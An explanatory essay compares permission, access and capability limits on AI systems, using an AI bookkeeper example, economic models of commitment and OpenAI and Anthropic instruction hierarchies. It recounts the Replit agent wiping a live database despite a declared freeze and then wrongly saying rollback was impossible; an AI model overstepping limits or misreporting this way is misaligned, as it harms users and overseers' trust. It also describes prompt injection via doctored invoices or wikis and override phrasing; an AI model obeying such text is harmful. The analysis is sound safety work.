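# Limiting an AI by permission or by ability: how easily each limit is lifted

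## Two ways to limit an AI: withholding permission and removing ability

There are broadly two ways to limit an AI system that acts for people, for instance by answering customers, writing software or keeping accounts. One is to withhold permission, which means telling the system not to do something and relying on it to comply. The other is to remove ability, so that the system could not do the thing even if it tried. Both may work equally well on an ordinary day, but a permission is much easier to restore. A new instruction can widen a permission in seconds, whereas restoring a missing ability takes data, skill, money and time. That speed is useful when circumstances have changed and the old rule has become a nuisance, but it is a risk when the new instruction comes from an impostor or a manager who has been deceived.

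A small furniture company, for example, uses an AI bookkeeper to read incoming invoices, match them against the bank statement and prepare the monthly accounts. The owner is happy for it to do all of this, but she never wants it to send a payment. She can tell it not to pay anyone, keep the bank password from it, or use a bookkeeper that lacks the skill to make a payment.

### Told not to, locked out, or unable

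Suppose first that the bookkeeper has the password and knows how to make a bank transfer. Only an instruction in the text it reads before starting work stops it from making one. This is a permission limit, a rule about what an AI may do, or what people may use it for, that works only if the AI or its users follow it. Many such rules apply to people rather than to the software. For example, the firm that sells the bookkeeper might forbid its customers, by contract, to let it handle payments. The program may contain nothing that reflects this rule, in which case the limit depends on the furniture company honouring the contract.

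Developers can also train the bookkeeper to decline whenever someone asks it to pay. A trained rule is often harder to get around than a written instruction, but it is still a permission limit, because the bookkeeper still has the skill and the right wording may bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time, even though training models to resist attack had improved over the year.

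Without the password, the bookkeeper could still fill in the transfer form correctly, but the bank's computer would reject the request. Withholding the password is an access limit, an outside barrier that leaves the AI's skill intact. Other examples are a computing environment with no connection to the bank and a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and blocks or redirects the risky ones.

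A capability limit is the absence of the knowledge or skill itself. The third bookkeeper could not pay a supplier even with the password and the owner's permission. This kind of limit is also the hardest to create. A program that reconciles bank statements all day sees payees, account numbers, references and dates, which make up most of a payment, so it would be difficult to make it good at reconciling statements without it also learning how to make payments.

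### Who can change the limit

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI should follow. The bookkeeper has several: the developer that trained it, the furniture company, and the clerk who types requests to it. The term comes from economics, where a principal hires an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, gives the example of a buyer who pays someone to view houses for him. The agent wants the fee, won't have to live in the house, and can lie about how many he has seen. With an AI bookkeeper, the principals can also disagree with each other. The clerk may want an invoice paid today that the owner would rather look at first, so someone has to decide in advance whose instructions take priority.

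Lifting a limit lets the AI do more, and tightening it lets the AI do less. The restoration cost is whatever someone needs to lift the limit: money, computing, data, expertise and time. It depends on who is trying. The owner can lift her own prohibition with one sentence, while the clerk may need to send a convincing email in the owner's name. A thief outside the company must first find a way to send text to the AI bookkeeper, but a doctored invoice might be enough, since reading invoices is the program's job.

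Access limits vary the most in how hard they are to lift, depending on who is trying. For the AI bookkeeper, a missing password is about as effective a limit as a missing skill. Rewording the request or claiming that the owner has approved it does not help, because the bank checks only the password. An outsider who has taken over the conversation is blocked in the same way. But the company's administrator can open a settings page, tick the box beside "payments", and remove the limit as quickly as if it were a sentence in the instructions. So an access limit that is hard for the AI to get past may depend on how well the company protects the administrator's account and how she behaves when someone pressures her over the phone.

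Computer designers have built barriers with this property for decades. Henry Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) describes machines on which each program has a list of the files and devices it may use. Only the operating system or the hardware can edit that list, so it restricts ordinary programs but not whoever controls the operating system. Programs on these machines can also pass access to one another. If the furniture company's bookkeeper works alongside a program that has the bank password, that program could give the bookkeeper access to it.

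The entries on Levy's lists are called "capabilities". In computer security, a capability is a token or key that gives its holder permission to use something. The term means nearly the opposite in AI safety, where it refers to a skill that an AI has whether or not anyone permits its use.

### Bostrom's distinction

The distinction between what an AI can do and what it wants to do comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked how the makers of a machine far more intelligent than any human could keep it from causing a catastrophe. He sorted the possible answers into two groups. Capability control methods restrict what the AI can do. Motivation selection methods, as EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines them, influence what the AI wants to do.

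Two of Bostrom's capability control methods match the bookkeeper example well. Boxing reduces the AI's contact with the outside world, which makes it an access limit. In the extreme case, the machine would communicate through a teletype and answer only yes or no. Stunting hampers the machine itself with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data, and the last of these comes close to a capability limit. Bostrom also lists incentive schemes, which Danaher found hard to tell apart from motivation selection, and tripwires, which shut a project down when the AI crosses some line. Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) makes a tidier division between an AI's motivations and its options, and the options depend on both its capabilities and its environment.

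Permission limits have no exact counterpart in Bostrom's scheme. They depend on motivation, since the bookkeeper must be disposed to follow instructions, but the owner can reverse the rule without changing that disposition. If she forbids a payment on Monday and allows it on Tuesday, an obedient bookkeeper will follow both orders, and it will also obey anyone it mistakes for her. Obedience therefore does little to stop the people around the AI from lifting a permission limit, unless the AI is also somewhat willing to doubt an order.

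Bostrom had reservations about boxing and stunting, and several also apply to much less capable machines. As Danaher reports the argument, too much stunting leaves only dumb software, while too little leaves an AI that can overcome its handicap. Withholding data may not work for a related reason: a sufficiently able AI may infer a good deal about other subjects from a collection of facts about peptide chemistry, much as it could learn what a payment looks like from the bank statements.

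Boxing is weakest at the human end, because somebody has to pass questions in and carry answers out, and a clever machine might trick that person into releasing it. Bostrom had already worked on this problem with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* examines an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. For example, an oracle bookkeeper would only tell the owner which invoices to pay, and she would make the transfers herself, but a bad recommendation could still empty the account.

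Bostrom worried mostly about an AI that wants to get out, but some of the weaknesses he found lie with the people in charge. Sponsors may not tolerate the loss of usefulness from physical containment, and developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep halting their work. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* adds that boxing or stunting one AI does not stop a less careful rival from building an unrestricted one. These problems can arise without a superintelligence. A bookkeeping AI that cannot pay suppliers is a nuisance at the end of every month, and a competitor may have one that can. If the people in charge are a weak point, there is a case for making some limits hard for them to lift, though this reduces flexibility.

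### Where an AI's skills come from

How hard it is to withhold a skill depends on how the AI would have acquired it. The bookkeeper is probably a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the main stage of training, a computer shows the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The text happens to include banking guides, accounting textbooks and forum posts about bounced transfers, so a model that learns to predict it well also learns a fair amount about making payments, without anyone writing code for that skill.

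Fine-tuning, which comes after the main training, is further training on a small amount of new data, such as examples of good bookkeeping or of polite refusals to pay. It is part of what developers call post-training. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German technology site's account of that year's international report, notes that improvements in ability increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks at this stage. A model that lacks a skill after its main training can therefore still gain it later.

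Because the skill is not stored in a separate part of the model, a developer cannot simply delete it. One approach is data filtering, which removes the relevant material from the training text so the model never learns from it. The other is unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses the chosen knowledge. Both create a capability limit if they work. Researchers have measured how much retraining it takes to undo them.

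The furniture company may have a much easier option than retraining. A capable model can follow written directions, so the clerk could paste the bank's help page into the conversation, and the bookkeeper might be able to make a payment that afternoon. A lack of knowledge is a poor safeguard when one page can supply what is missing. Capability limits look more promising for skills that require a lot of background knowledge or practice, which making payments probably doesn't.

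How easily a limit can be lifted also depends on who has the weights. Many companies keep them on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the company can change its filters, retrain the model or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. If the bookkeeper is an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it becomes, in effect, its administrator, and can delete the instruction about payments, leave out the separate classifier program and fine-tune the refusals away. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European think tank's report on such models, says that they cannot be contained once released and that others can retrain them to bypass built-in safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 international report, says that misuse is also harder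 to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

If a model lacks some knowledge, the downloaded copy lacks it too, and anyone who wants to add it has to do the work. They may prefer to look for another model. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. With a lag that short, a limit on one company's model may be a poor guide to what its customers, or anyone else, will be able to do a year later.

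### Four questions to ask of any limit

Classifying a limit as one of permission, access or capability only partly shows how strong it is. It also helps to ask who can lift it, how much money and effort that would take, how quickly they could do it, and whether anyone could restore the limit afterwards.

A list of who could lift the limit should include people who have no right to lift it. At the furniture company, the list includes the owner and the administrator, but also the clerk with a forged email and the supplier with a doctored invoice. It also includes the software firm, since an update could add a payments feature that nobody at the company asked for.

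The cost of lifting a limit is the cost of the cheapest way to get around it. Training an AI bookkeeper that can't make payments to do so might take a specialist several weeks, but that doesn't matter if a rival product already makes payments for a small monthly fee.

Whether a limit can be lifted quickly enough depends on the deadline. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the money arrives by five o'clock. The owner can withdraw an instruction by then, and the administrator can probably enter a password, but no one will have retrained the model. The company will lose its timber if the threat is real, but if the supplier is a fraud, the delay gives the owner time to ring the real one.

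A limit on permission is easier to restore than a limit on ability. The owner can reinstate the instruction and change the password, and the limit then works as well as before, though any money already paid out may be lost for good. Once someone has trained the bookkeeper to make payments, however, removing that skill takes another round of unlearning, which may not work. If the retrained weights are on the internet, restricting the company's own copy does not affect the others.

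## When a limit should be hard to lift

There is an argument that the owner of the furniture company should make it hard for herself to lift the limit on payments, even though she would probably like to be free to change her mind. Anyone who can lift a limit will sometimes do so for a bad reason, because they have misread the situation, been threatened or been lied to. The owner cannot always tell at the time that this is happening, since a forged email from a supplier looks like a real one. If she could spot every forgery, she could turn down the bad requests herself and would not need a limit.

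The argument needs two more premises. She has to be a better judge beforehand than in the moment, at least about requests of this kind, and she needs a way to bind herself that she can't undo under the same pressure. If all of this holds, she may be better off with fewer choices later. This isn't certain, because anything that stops her from paying a fraudster in a hurry will also stop her from paying a real supplier in a hurry.

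### Tying yourself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later orders them to let him go. The sailors have wax in their ears, so the song cannot affect them.

The political theorist Jon Elster uses this story to study why people restrict their own freedom. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), he writes that they want protection from passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, which means planning one thing and then preferring another when the moment comes. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. All four have counterparts at the furniture company. The bookkeeper might lack the skill to pay, the skill might be expensive to restore, the bank might hold every payment for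 a day, or the administrator might not know the password, in which case no caller can talk her into revealing it.

The people Elster describes mostly struggle against their own desires. An administrator deceived by a fraudulent phone call has the same goals as before but is wrong about the facts. The same devices can still help her, because a bank that holds payments for a day does so regardless of why they are made.

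Binding oneself can also discourage threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that someone who is unable to give in can be in a stronger position than someone who is free to. A robber gains nothing by threatening a shop assistant who cannot open a time-locked safe. But the lock only deters robbers who know about it and believe it is real, so the shop should put a notice on the door.

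People also abandon good plans when nobody has deceived or threatened them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a government can do badly by making the best available decision at each moment, even if everyone agrees on its aims and it knows the effects of its actions. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government may announce that it will not pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, defending them is sensible. People foresee this, so they build. The furniture company has the same problem if the owner forbids last-minute payments but allows one whenever the alternative is a missed delivery. Her clerk then has little reason to send the invoices in early.

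Many writers have described constitutions as a political version of Ulysses's ropes. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), Elster quotes Spinoza's remark that even the kings of Persia could not repeal a law once they had established it. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, where officials who want to be rid of Daniel persuade King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but the king. Daniel prays anyway. Darius realizes his mistake too late and spends the rest of the day trying to save Daniel, but he cannot repeal the decree and has to send him to the lions. A rule that nobody can repeal keeps a bad decision in force as firmly as a good one, so people who make a limit hard to lift should probably also be slow to adopt it.

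### The value of waiting

There is also an economic argument for keeping options open, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The paper considers the choice between developing a stretch of wilderness now and leaving it alone until more is known about its worth. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, a step that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn something in the meantime.

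Suppose a specialist offers to remove the bookkeeper's payment skill permanently. Fraud against such systems is equally likely to turn out common or rare. Removal saves the company 100 if fraud is common and costs it 60 in lost convenience if fraud is rare, so removing the skill today is worth 20 on average. If the owner waits a year to find out, she gives up a fifth of the possible saving but will remove the skill only if fraud is common. Waiting is worth 40 on average, so she should wait, even though removal today looked worthwhile on its own.

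Option value favours whichever step people can take back, which might be lifting a limit or keeping it. This seems to favour permission limits, since the owner can lift and tighten them as she learns. But lifting a limit on an AI can be irreversible, for example once retrained weights are on the internet. In Arrow and Fisher's case, development was the irreversible step, so their argument supported leaving the restriction in place.

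### How much freedom to leave

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who decides today how much freedom to give herself tomorrow over spending and saving. More freedom lets her respond to how badly she needs money, which she will learn only tomorrow, but it also lets her give in to the temptation to spend too much.

Let c be what she spends tomorrow and k what she saves for later. U and W measure the satisfaction she gets from each, and θ is her need for money. Today she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), but tomorrow she will maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is between 0 and 1 and a smaller β means a stronger temptation. Only she will observe θ, so she cannot write a contract that allows extra spending when the need is real. Complete freedom is best if there is no temptation (β = 1), and leaving her no choice is best if there is temptation but she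 already knows θ.

With both, the best rule includes a minimum level of saving, and under fairly broad conditions it leaves people completely free above that minimum. This is because temptation makes a need of θ look like a need of θ/β. If β is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5, anyone whose real need is above 1.2 will want to spend more than even the greatest need could justify. Freedom is no use to that person, and the best cut-off is somewhat below 1.2.

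The cut-off is the need θ at which θ/β equals the average need of everyone at or above it. If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the cut-off is about 1.23 when β is 0.9, so the minimum binds in the 27% of cases where need is greatest. When β is 0.8, the cut-off is 1.0 and the minimum binds half the time. When β is 0.5, the minimum always binds, leaving no freedom.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", in which the person has to waste some resources to make certain choices. The waste helps nobody directly, but it can discourage people from exaggerating their needs.

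Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. In that case, the minimum becomes a cap on spending. The equivalent for the bookkeeper would be permission to pay small invoices but not large ones. This may well be better than a complete ban, since it keeps most of the convenience and limits the damage.

A plain cap works badly when someone really needs to exceed it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit that costs something but reveals the true need. If the audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. People choose freely up to the cap, and anyone who wants to go well beyond it must be audited. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap the audit is. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only the intermediate claims, but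 the rule-maker must then stick to decisions that look wasteful after the audit.

One example from practice is Germany's limit on government borrowing. Until 2010 the government could exceed it when there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean many things. The later clause refers to natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both its use and a repayment plan.

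In both models, though, the person asking for more freedom is biased but is who she claims to be. Halac and Yared also assume for most purposes that an audit always finds the truth. An attacker trying to lift an AI's limit will try to deceive the checker, so it matters how often the checks fail.

### A model of requests to lift a limit

Imagine a stream of requests to lift a limit. A share g of them is genuine, and granting one of these is worth G. The rest are bad, and granting one causes a loss of L. Reviewers grant genuine requests at rate a and bad ones at rate b. The average value of each request is then

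gaG − (1 − g)bL

A limit that nobody can ever lift has a value of 0 on this scale, because it produces neither the gains nor the losses.

Suppose that 90% of requests are genuine and worth 10 each, while a bad one causes a loss of 500 if it succeeds. If reviewers grant 95% of the genuine requests, the average gain is 8.55 per request. If they also grant 20% of the bad ones, the average loss is 10, for a net loss of 1.45. The company would do better with a limit that nobody could lift, even though most requests are genuine. If reviewers grant only 10% of the bad requests, the result is a net gain of 3.55. They break even when they grant 17.1% of the bad requests.

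So the case for a permanent limit depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, which is hard to know. A company may hear about the frauds that succeeded, but it may never learn whether a request it refused was genuine. The case also depends on the loss, L. If L is 50 rather than 500, even the careless reviewers produce a healthy surplus.

An average can also hide a serious risk. One request in ten is bad, and the better reviewers approve one in ten of those, so each request has a 1% chance of wrongly lifting the limit. The chance of getting through 100 requests without a wrongful lifting is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A company that can absorb a loss of 500 may accept this, since it comes out ahead on average. If one wrongful lifting would ruin the company, L should include everything it would have earned afterwards, and it may no longer come out ahead.

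Now suppose the company pays a restoration cost of 2 each time it lifts the limit. If this deters nobody, the value with the better reviewers falls from 3.55 to 1.82. A cost helps only if it deters bad requests more than genuine ones, as it might if most bad requests come from pranksters or bored employees. But if the person asking has to pay 12, a clerk with an errand worth 10 will give up, while a thief who hopes to steal 400 will not. The cost filters people by their resources and patience, which are poor evidence of whether their requests are legitimate.

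A delay has a similar weakness, but it also gives the reviewers time to check. Suppose every request has to wait a day, which reduces the worth of a genuine one from 10 to 8. If the careless reviewers spend the day phoning people and grant only 5% of the bad requests, the value rises from −1.45 to +4.34. If they do nothing, it falls to −3.16. A delay also works better against an attacker who needs the money today than against one who can submit the request a week early.

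### When there is no time to restore an ability

The main objection to removing an ability from an AI is that nobody can restore it in time for a real emergency. Armed forces have reason to worry about this, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its model Claude was partly about who controls the limits in wartime.

The objection is a good one if emergency requests are valuable enough. In the version of the model with careless reviewers, suppose one request in a thousand is a genuine emergency. The easily lifted limit then beats one that nobody can lift only if an emergency request is worth more than about 1,540, or 154 times as much as an ordinary request. A furniture company probably never has such an emergency, but a hospital or an electricity network might.

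If an emergency is worth 5,000, the limit that can be lifted instantly is worth about +3.3 per request. The version with a day's delay and better checking is worth about +4.3, even if every emergency request is useless by the next day. The instant version is better only when an emergency is worth more than about 6,100.

These figures assume that reviewers are as careful in an emergency as at any other time. They probably aren't, and fraudsters know it, which is why so many forged emails claim to be urgent. If the possibility of an emergency leads reviewers to grant 30% of bad requests instead of 20%, the instant version falls back to about −1.7.

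It also matters whether the AI is the only way to do the job. The owner can still log in to the bank and pay the supplier herself, so she loses about an hour but still gets the timber. Removing an ability from an AI is much more dangerous once the people around it have forgotten how to do the work or no longer have the equipment.

### What governments have done with emergency powers

States of emergency offer some evidence on whether gaining extra powers quickly helps. They lift permission limits by letting a government do things the constitution normally forbids. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for them.

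Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, asked whether wider emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only years with a substantial disaster. They gave each constitution two scores from 0 to 1, one for how easily the government could declare an emergency and one for how much power it then gained, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They compared these scores with the number of people killed, allowing for the number affected, population, income, type of government and several other differences.

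Countries that gave their governments wider emergency powers tended to have more deaths in disasters. With the logarithm of deaths as the outcome, the coefficient was 0.807 (standard error 0.296). Taken literally, a country at the top of the scale would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar country at the bottom, and a difference of a quarter of the scale would mean about 22% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. How easily the government could declare an emergency had no clear effect overall, although in earthquakes and floods, easier declarations were associated with more deaths as the size of the disaster increased.

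Bjørnskov and Voigt read this as evidence that governments use the powers for other purposes. They may be right, but the results were the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which makes it harder to blame the use of the powers. Countries that write broad powers into their constitutions may also differ in ways the controls miss, such as how well their civil services work. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that broad powers don't reliably save lives than that they cause deaths.

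The study weakens the claim that emergencies call for wide new permissions, but it provides little evidence about what happens when abilities are missing. A government without emergency powers still has its boats, trucks and doctors, and lacks only permission to use them in certain ways.

The evidence that governments misuse emergency powers is more direct. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful, and found that autocracies were the more frequent offenders. *This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that 99 governments had declared an emergency because of Covid-19 by 10 May 2020, and that many used the occasion to restrict the media. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, by contrast with the earlier pattern, unlawful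 emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk.

Powers that a government takes in a crisis may also do lasting damage. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises themselves presumably explain some of this increase, since a country that declares an emergency is often already in trouble.

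There may still be good reasons to have emergency rules. In *Contracting for Catastrophe* (2021), Voigt considers whether citizens could justify such rules as something they would agree to in advance. One possible reason is that a rule written in calm times protects politicians and voters from the urge to act for the sake of acting after a disaster. On that view, an emergency clause is itself a way for people to restrain their future choices, provided that it limits the extra powers as well as granting them.

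### Delays and second signatures

A permission limit can be made hard to lift. The owner could require a day's wait and the agreement of two people before anyone changes the bookkeeper's instructions, while leaving its skill intact. If this works, she gets much of the protection that removing the skill would give, and she can still lift the limit after a day.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much a second signature helps. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a request, and each approves 95% of genuine requests and 20% of bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they approve about 90% of genuine requests and only 4% of bad ones.

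| Arrangement | Bad requests granted | Value per request | Chance of no wrongful lifting in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | −1.45 | 13% |
| One reviewer, with a day's delay and better checks | 5% | +4.34 | 61% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 4% | +6.12 | 67% |
| Three reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 0.8% | +7.32 | 92% |
| Two reviewers, half of whose mistakes coincide | 10% | +3.12 | 37% |

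A fourth independent reviewer would lower the value slightly, to 7.25, because the extra genuine requests lost would outweigh the extra frauds prevented. But these values depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. In the last row, half of the bad requests that fool one reviewer also fool the other, and much of the benefit disappears. If both people read the same forged email, or the junior one signs whatever the senior one has signed, the company in effect has only one reviewer. Attackers have deceived several approvers at once before. Ulysses's crew were useful because they could not hear the song, and a second approver should likewise get her information from a different source, for instance by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had.

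People also bypass approvers. In Serbia, the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before it declared a Covid emergency. It then argued that parliament could not meet, so parliament never gave the confirmation that the constitution requires. The Argentine president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. *This time is different* finds that many governments used decrees as a substitute for declaring one.

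*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This might be because governments are tempted to skip a demanding procedure, or because there are more steps to get wrong. Either way, adding approvers may not always make a limit stronger, and any added approval has to be harder to avoid than to obtain.

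For the bookkeeper, that means the payment system itself should refuse a change with only one approval, so that nobody can skip the second by claiming to be in a hurry. Editing the list of approvers should also take two approvals. Otherwise, the administrator could add her own second account to the list, and a caller who had persuaded her to lift the limit would only have to persuade her to do that too.

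## Lifting an AI agent's limits with one instruction

The owner of the furniture company would have to arrange a second signature or a day's delay herself. An AI agent on its ordinary settings will usually do more as soon as one person with enough authority tells it to. An agent is an AI that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email, as well as answering questions. The companies that make agents therefore have to decide how much weight to give each source of instructions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their decisions.

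### Who may change what

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, publicly describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three layers. OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what both allow.

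Anthropic has a similar ranking for its model Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the company's constitution, which plays a direct part in Claude's training. Anthropic comes first, then "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude), and then users. OpenAI calls such businesses "developers".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. An AI that follows rules is easier to predict. Relying on judgement helps an AI handle cases nobody foresaw, but may also make it easier to sway with a good story.

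In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) divided the three layers into five levels of authority. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged a year later.

| Level | Who sets the rule | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | No message can; OpenAI has to change the Spec |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | A message from OpenAI |
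| Developer | The business, or a default in the Spec | An explicit instruction from the business |
| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | An explicit instruction from the user or the business |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | A hint from the context |

At the bottom level, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Further up, in one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to tutor a schoolchild in algebra by giving only hints. If the pupil orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

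For the AI bookkeeper, the business is the software firm that sells it, and the owner and the clerk are both users. If the firm has instructed the bookkeeper never to start a payment, neither user can change that by typing. If the firm has not banned payments, the owner can type her own ban, but a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If she types "never pay anyone" and the clerk types "pay this one" later in the same conversation, the bookkeeper follows the clerk's instruction. To make her ban hold, she has to get it into the firm's instructions, perhaps through a setting that only she can change.

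Text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, has no authority, so the agent should not make a payment because of an instruction in a doctored invoice. But a user can give a text authority. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has edited to add instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The model should stop and ask, but whether it does will depend on how odd the added instructions look. Anyone who can edit the wiki may therefore be able to widen the agent's permissions.

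### Limits that no instruction should lift

Neither a business nor a user can change root rules. Most are prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm to people, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the ranking. OpenAI also lists uses that it will never allow, including creating biological or nuclear weapons, child abuse and mass surveillance. Mowshowitz reports no change to that list in October 2026.

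Even a system message cannot lift a root rule. In another of OpenAI's examples, a system message tells the model that it is in a "safety testing mode" and should ignore every safety policy. The model should still refuse. OpenAI adds that models without such restrictions can be very useful for safety testing, but that its public models should not drop a root rule because of a message.

OpenAI can rewrite its own rules, but how quickly a change affects a model depends on how the model gets the rule. Lawfare points out that system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation, may change rapidly. A rule the model learned in training takes longer to change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

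The same lag means that a root rule may be written into the Spec before any model follows it reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A root rule is still a permission limit, and attackers can sometimes get around it as they do other trained refusals. OpenAI says it also relies on monitoring and other layers of protection, and companies put safeguard classifiers around public models.

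Which rules are fixed and which are adjustable can also change. Until October 2026, the duty to control side effects, by preferring reversible steps, making backups and avoiding nasty surprises, was a root rule. OpenAI has since made it a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. OpenAI deliberately allows this kind of freedom for most defaults. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and businesses can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection.

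### More scrutiny for requests to unlock

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should look harder at a request to unlock a behaviour than at a request to be more careful.

This is because obeying a forged message that loosens a limit can do more harm than obeying one that tightens it. Suppose the bookkeeper receives a message in the owner's name and cannot tell whether she wrote it. If the message is forged, obeying "check with me before every payment" would lose the company a few minutes a day until somebody noticed, while obeying "stop checking with me" could lose it everything in the account. The bookkeeper can therefore safely obey the first message without knowing who sent it, and question only the second. This is useful because an AI often has little beyond the text itself to go on, and people make false claims about who they are.

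OpenAI's October 2025 Spec sets a similar rule for agents. An agent and its user agree on a scope for each task, which covers what the agent may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask. Only the original user or business can widen the scope, and the agent must not go beyond it even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. The scope also expires after a set time, and the agent then stops until someone confirms a new one. The agent may not hack, deceive or acquire resources without explicit authorisation.

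Extra scrutiny doesn't help much if the real owner has been deceived, since she is entitled to unlock payments and will sound convincing when she asks. Tightening a limit can also do harm, as when an impostor tells the bookkeeper to hold every invoice in the week the rent is due. Some requests are hard to classify as loosening or tightening. An instruction to stop emailing the owner about small discrepancies looks cautious because the bookkeeper does less, but it also removes the owner's best chance of noticing a theft.

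The asymmetry applies only when somebody asks for a limit to be lifted, and nobody had asked for that in the best-known failure of an agent's permissions.

### The Replit database

On Replit, people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an application with it. He enjoyed using it and ran up more than $600 in extra charges in three and a half days.

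By 18 July he had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* gives the wording as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

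The agent could do this because it had direct access to the live data while it was developing the application. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, since its team had never imagined that the preview and development versions would share a database. The freeze was therefore purely a permission limit, imposed only by written instructions.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at seeing empty query results (Fortune, 2025). This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model produces an account of its own behaviour in the same way as it produces any other text, and the agent was wrong about a much simpler matter in the same conversation. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described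 a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the records permanently.

He kept using the service. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried another freeze on 20 July and that the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that there was no way to enforce a freeze in applications of this kind.

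Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and build a planning mode in which users could discuss the work without putting their code at risk. Only the separation prevents the agent from reaching live data during ordinary development. Better rollback makes a deletion easier to undo, and the planning mode helps only while the user stays in it.

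### Would a missing password have prevented it?

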